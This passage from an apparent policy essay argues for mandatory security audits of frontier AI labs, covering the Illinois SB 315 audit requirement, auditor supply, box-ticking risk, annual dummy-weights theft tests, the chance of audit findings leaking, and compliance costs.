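The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is plausible, and RAND also doubts that labs would build the most advanced defences without outside pressure. Anthropic's hardening effort in 2026 is evidence both for and against the second premise. The company spent heavily though no law required it to, but only after its models had become attractive to steal. A rule that applies to every lab also removes an excuse, because a lab that slows its research to improve its security no longer falls behind rivals that don't. The conclusion depends on the quality of the audits.

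Opponents point out that qualified auditors are scarce, mainly because few people understand both AI clusters and state attackers. The total number needed is small, though. If ten labs each needed eight people for 12 weeks a year, that would be 960 person-weeks, or about 21 people working 46 weeks each. Even the few hundred people who assess model safety full-time could cover that, and ordinary network security employs vastly more. Illinois has allowed until 2028 for more specialists to be trained, and guaranteed demand should help. A law could also excuse labs that can't find anyone, though a lab might not search very hard. The EU's Code does this for model evaluations, after a search such as a public call open for 20 business days.

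The complaint about box-ticking is more serious, and it applies to Illinois, where the lab writes the framework that the auditor checks it against. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) nonetheless describes the law as a move from having companies document how they manage risk to having them demonstrate that their processes work as intended. The allegations about Delve's certificates suggest what can happen when clients mostly want the certificate itself. Lawmakers could fix a good part of this by requiring labs to let outsiders try to steal a dummy weights file every year, and to publish the result alongside the audit. Staff could still prepare for that test, but they would have to improve the defences to do so.

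Audits also concentrate secrets, because an auditor holds a list of the weaknesses of each lab it audits. Suppose five labs use five different auditors, each with an independent 2 percent chance per year of having its files stolen. The chance that at least one lab's list leaks in a year is about 10 percent. If all five labs use the same auditor, that chance falls to 2 percent, but a theft exposes all five lists. The expected number of leaked lists is the same in both cases, unless the shared auditor attracts better attackers.

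The EU has already accepted some of this risk, because signatories must describe all their security measures for each model to the AI Office. Auditors and regulators can reduce the risk by using the lab's laptops and reading rooms. A lab can also recover more easily from a leaked list of weaknesses than from leaked weights, because it can fix the weaknesses.

The Illinois audit requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million audit would cost any of them less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. Industry groups object to the cost of following several states' rules at once, and Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argues in CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* that conflicting state laws will hurt start-ups. That may be true of laws on chatbots, but it is a weaker objection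 to the audit requirement.
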